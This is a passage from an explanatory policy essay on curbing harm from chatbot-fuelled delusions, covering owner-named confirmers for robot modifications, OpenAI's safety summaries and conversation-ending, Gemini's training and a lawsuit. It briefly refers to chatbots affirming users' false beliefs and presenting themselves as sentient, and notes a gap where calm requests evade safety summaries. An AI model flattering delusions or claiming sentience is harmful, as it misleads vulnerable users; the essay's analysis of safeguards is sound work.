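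A robot maker could let the owner name someone during the initial setup who would have to confirm requests to disable obstacle avoidance or install unofficial firmware. Owners could make this choice while they were well, as some people do when they give a relative limited powers over their bank account.

OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide in support of its feature. It has published no results on whether the alerts help, and the guidance is not evidence about buying or altering robots. James's history is mixed evidence, since his friends responded well to the full story but his wife heard only the cover story. A second person who hears only the owner's explanation may approve the request, but sharing the conversation with that person reveals things the owner wanted to keep private.

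Some owners have nobody suitable to name, and for others the obvious choice would be a controlling partner. Compulsory confirmation would also treat capable adults as if they could not manage their own property. Confirmation makes more sense as an option, although the people who most need it may be the least likely to sign up.

### Changing the conversation itself

An AI company can act before anyone has ordered a robot and without telling another person. It could train its model to question a false belief, decline to help with a dangerous plan or end the conversation. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the user's account after several such chats.

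The best published evidence comes from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a long conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. The summaries address the problem Sharma and colleagues faced in studying one chat at a time.

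In OpenAI's own tests using long simulated conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measured only the model's replies, so they don't show whether real people changed their plans.

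Google has taken a similar approach. Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, write that the company has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to separate a user's experience from objective fact. They give no test results and don't mention alerting another person. According to CTV News, Joel Gavalas is asking a court to go further by banning AI systems from presenting themselves as sentient and requiring Gemini to end conversations involving self-harm.

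A ban on claims of sentience would be relevant to both Gavalas and James. It would also restrict fiction and honest discussion of whether AI could be conscious, so a narrower rule for users who sincerely ask would be better. Ending a conversation abruptly is also risky, because someone who already thinks the company is silencing a friend may see it as proof.

Chatbots can also protect people from deception. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A chatbot that had not been part of his earlier conversations also helped Allan Brooks give up his false discovery. A company could do something similar by having a separate model, without the main chatbot's persona or its history with the user,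 review a plan before the main chatbot helps with it.

OpenAI's safety summaries currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. A user who calmly asks for help giving a chatbot a robot body might not trigger one, even after weeks of conversation about rescuing the chatbot.
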